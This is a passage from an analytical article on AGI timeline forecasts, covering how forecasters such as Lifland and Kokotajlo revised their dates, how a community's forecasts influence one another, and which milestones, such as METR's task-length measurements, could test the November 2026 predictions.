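Forecasters in a community can also shorten their timelines because they influence one another. Lifland's median fell from 2038 to 2035 in the middle of 2024, which he attributes at least partly to spending time around people with shorter timelines. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project gave some weight to company researchers' repeated statements that automated research was coming soon. It reasoned that if nobody at the companies expected this by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it, so the fact that some people there do expect it must be some evidence for it. That is correct, but the evidence is very weak if those researchers would say "soon" anyway.

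Forecasters can also influence each other toward later dates. In 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic persuaded Kokotajlo to make his forecast a year later, and he delayed it again after a conversation with another forecaster, Ryan Greenblatt. The podcast host Rob Wiblin (2026) says that short timelines spread across the whole AI world after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, but that by the second half of 2025 people's dates were even later than before those models. He asks whether this was just a change of mood.

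In November 2026, forecasts shifted towards earlier dates. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists others who reconsidered after METR's report, including Dwarkesh Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also shortened his AGI forecast in 2026, to two or three years (Kanchwala, 2026, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*). People who all read the same report should move in the same direction, and together they have only one report's worth of evidence, most of which the public can't see.

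Mowshowitz thinks the new dates are closer to the truth but worries that some people are overreacting. He also says many of the changes look like "people fixing their failure to update previously", because the companies had been describing the acceleration for months. The table gives him some support. A forecaster who expects to shorten their dates next year should shorten them now, so revisions shouldn't keep going in one direction. Lifland's dates went from 2060 to 2050, 2038, 2035, 2032 and then 2031. If each revision had been equally likely to go either way, all five would go in the same direction only about 6% of the time. Lifland may have met a series of real surprises, but he seems more likely to have been slow to abandon long timelines than to have overreacted.

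### What would change their minds?

The November forecasts are unusually easy to test. If 2028 ends without anything close to a superhuman AI researcher, and nobody has deliberately slowed development, Lifland and his colleagues will have predicted it too early. Mowshowitz, who puts the chance for 2027 somewhat below 50%, says this would surprise but not shock him. METR could provide an earlier test by repeating its assessment. If AI speeds up the research that improves it, the acceleration should be well above its present level by late 2027. A second estimate of about twice the old pace, or less, would suggest that this feedback loop is weak.

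Some sceptics have been just as specific. The title of *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* (2025) is a forecast that anyone will be able to check. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gave Anthropic's prediction about a 6% chance and described the intermediate progress needed for it to come true.

Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) moved its forecast later because 2025 had not brought unusually fast progress. It considered it unlikely that AI would complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability by the start of 2028. METR's record in May 2026 was about three hours. Reaching a working month of 167 hours by then would take nearly six doublings, or one every three and a half months. That is a little faster than even Kokotajlo's estimate from the spring, so reaching the milestone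 on time should make sceptics take early AGI much more seriously, but missing it by a few months would be only weak evidence that AGI is further off.

People whose only argument is that AGI forecasters have always been wrong can't name a milestone like this, because that argument stays just as strong until AGI arrives.

### Learning from history, or from results?

Nearly every change in forecasters' dates has an explanation that doesn't involve past forecasts. Researchers grew cautious in the 1970s when their programs stalled, and Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates later when progress seemed slow and earlier when it sped up. Forecasters who had never heard of Simon or Minsky would have done the same. To isolate the effect of knowing the record, we would need to compare forecasters who know it with forecasters who don't, but almost everyone who forecasts AGI today has heard that the early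 predictions failed.

It would help if forecasters published their corrections separately from their forecasts, as Lifland nearly does. In April 2025 two versions of his team's model gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman AI programmer, but he published 2030, partly because the model might be wrong or might have left something out. In January 2026 his forecast for automated programming was again later than the model's, by about a year and a half. But he put full AGI a year and a half earlier than the model did, because he thought it underestimated how quickly progress would speed up once programming was automated. When those systems arrive, anyone will be able to check whether his corrections made his dates more accurate than the model's.
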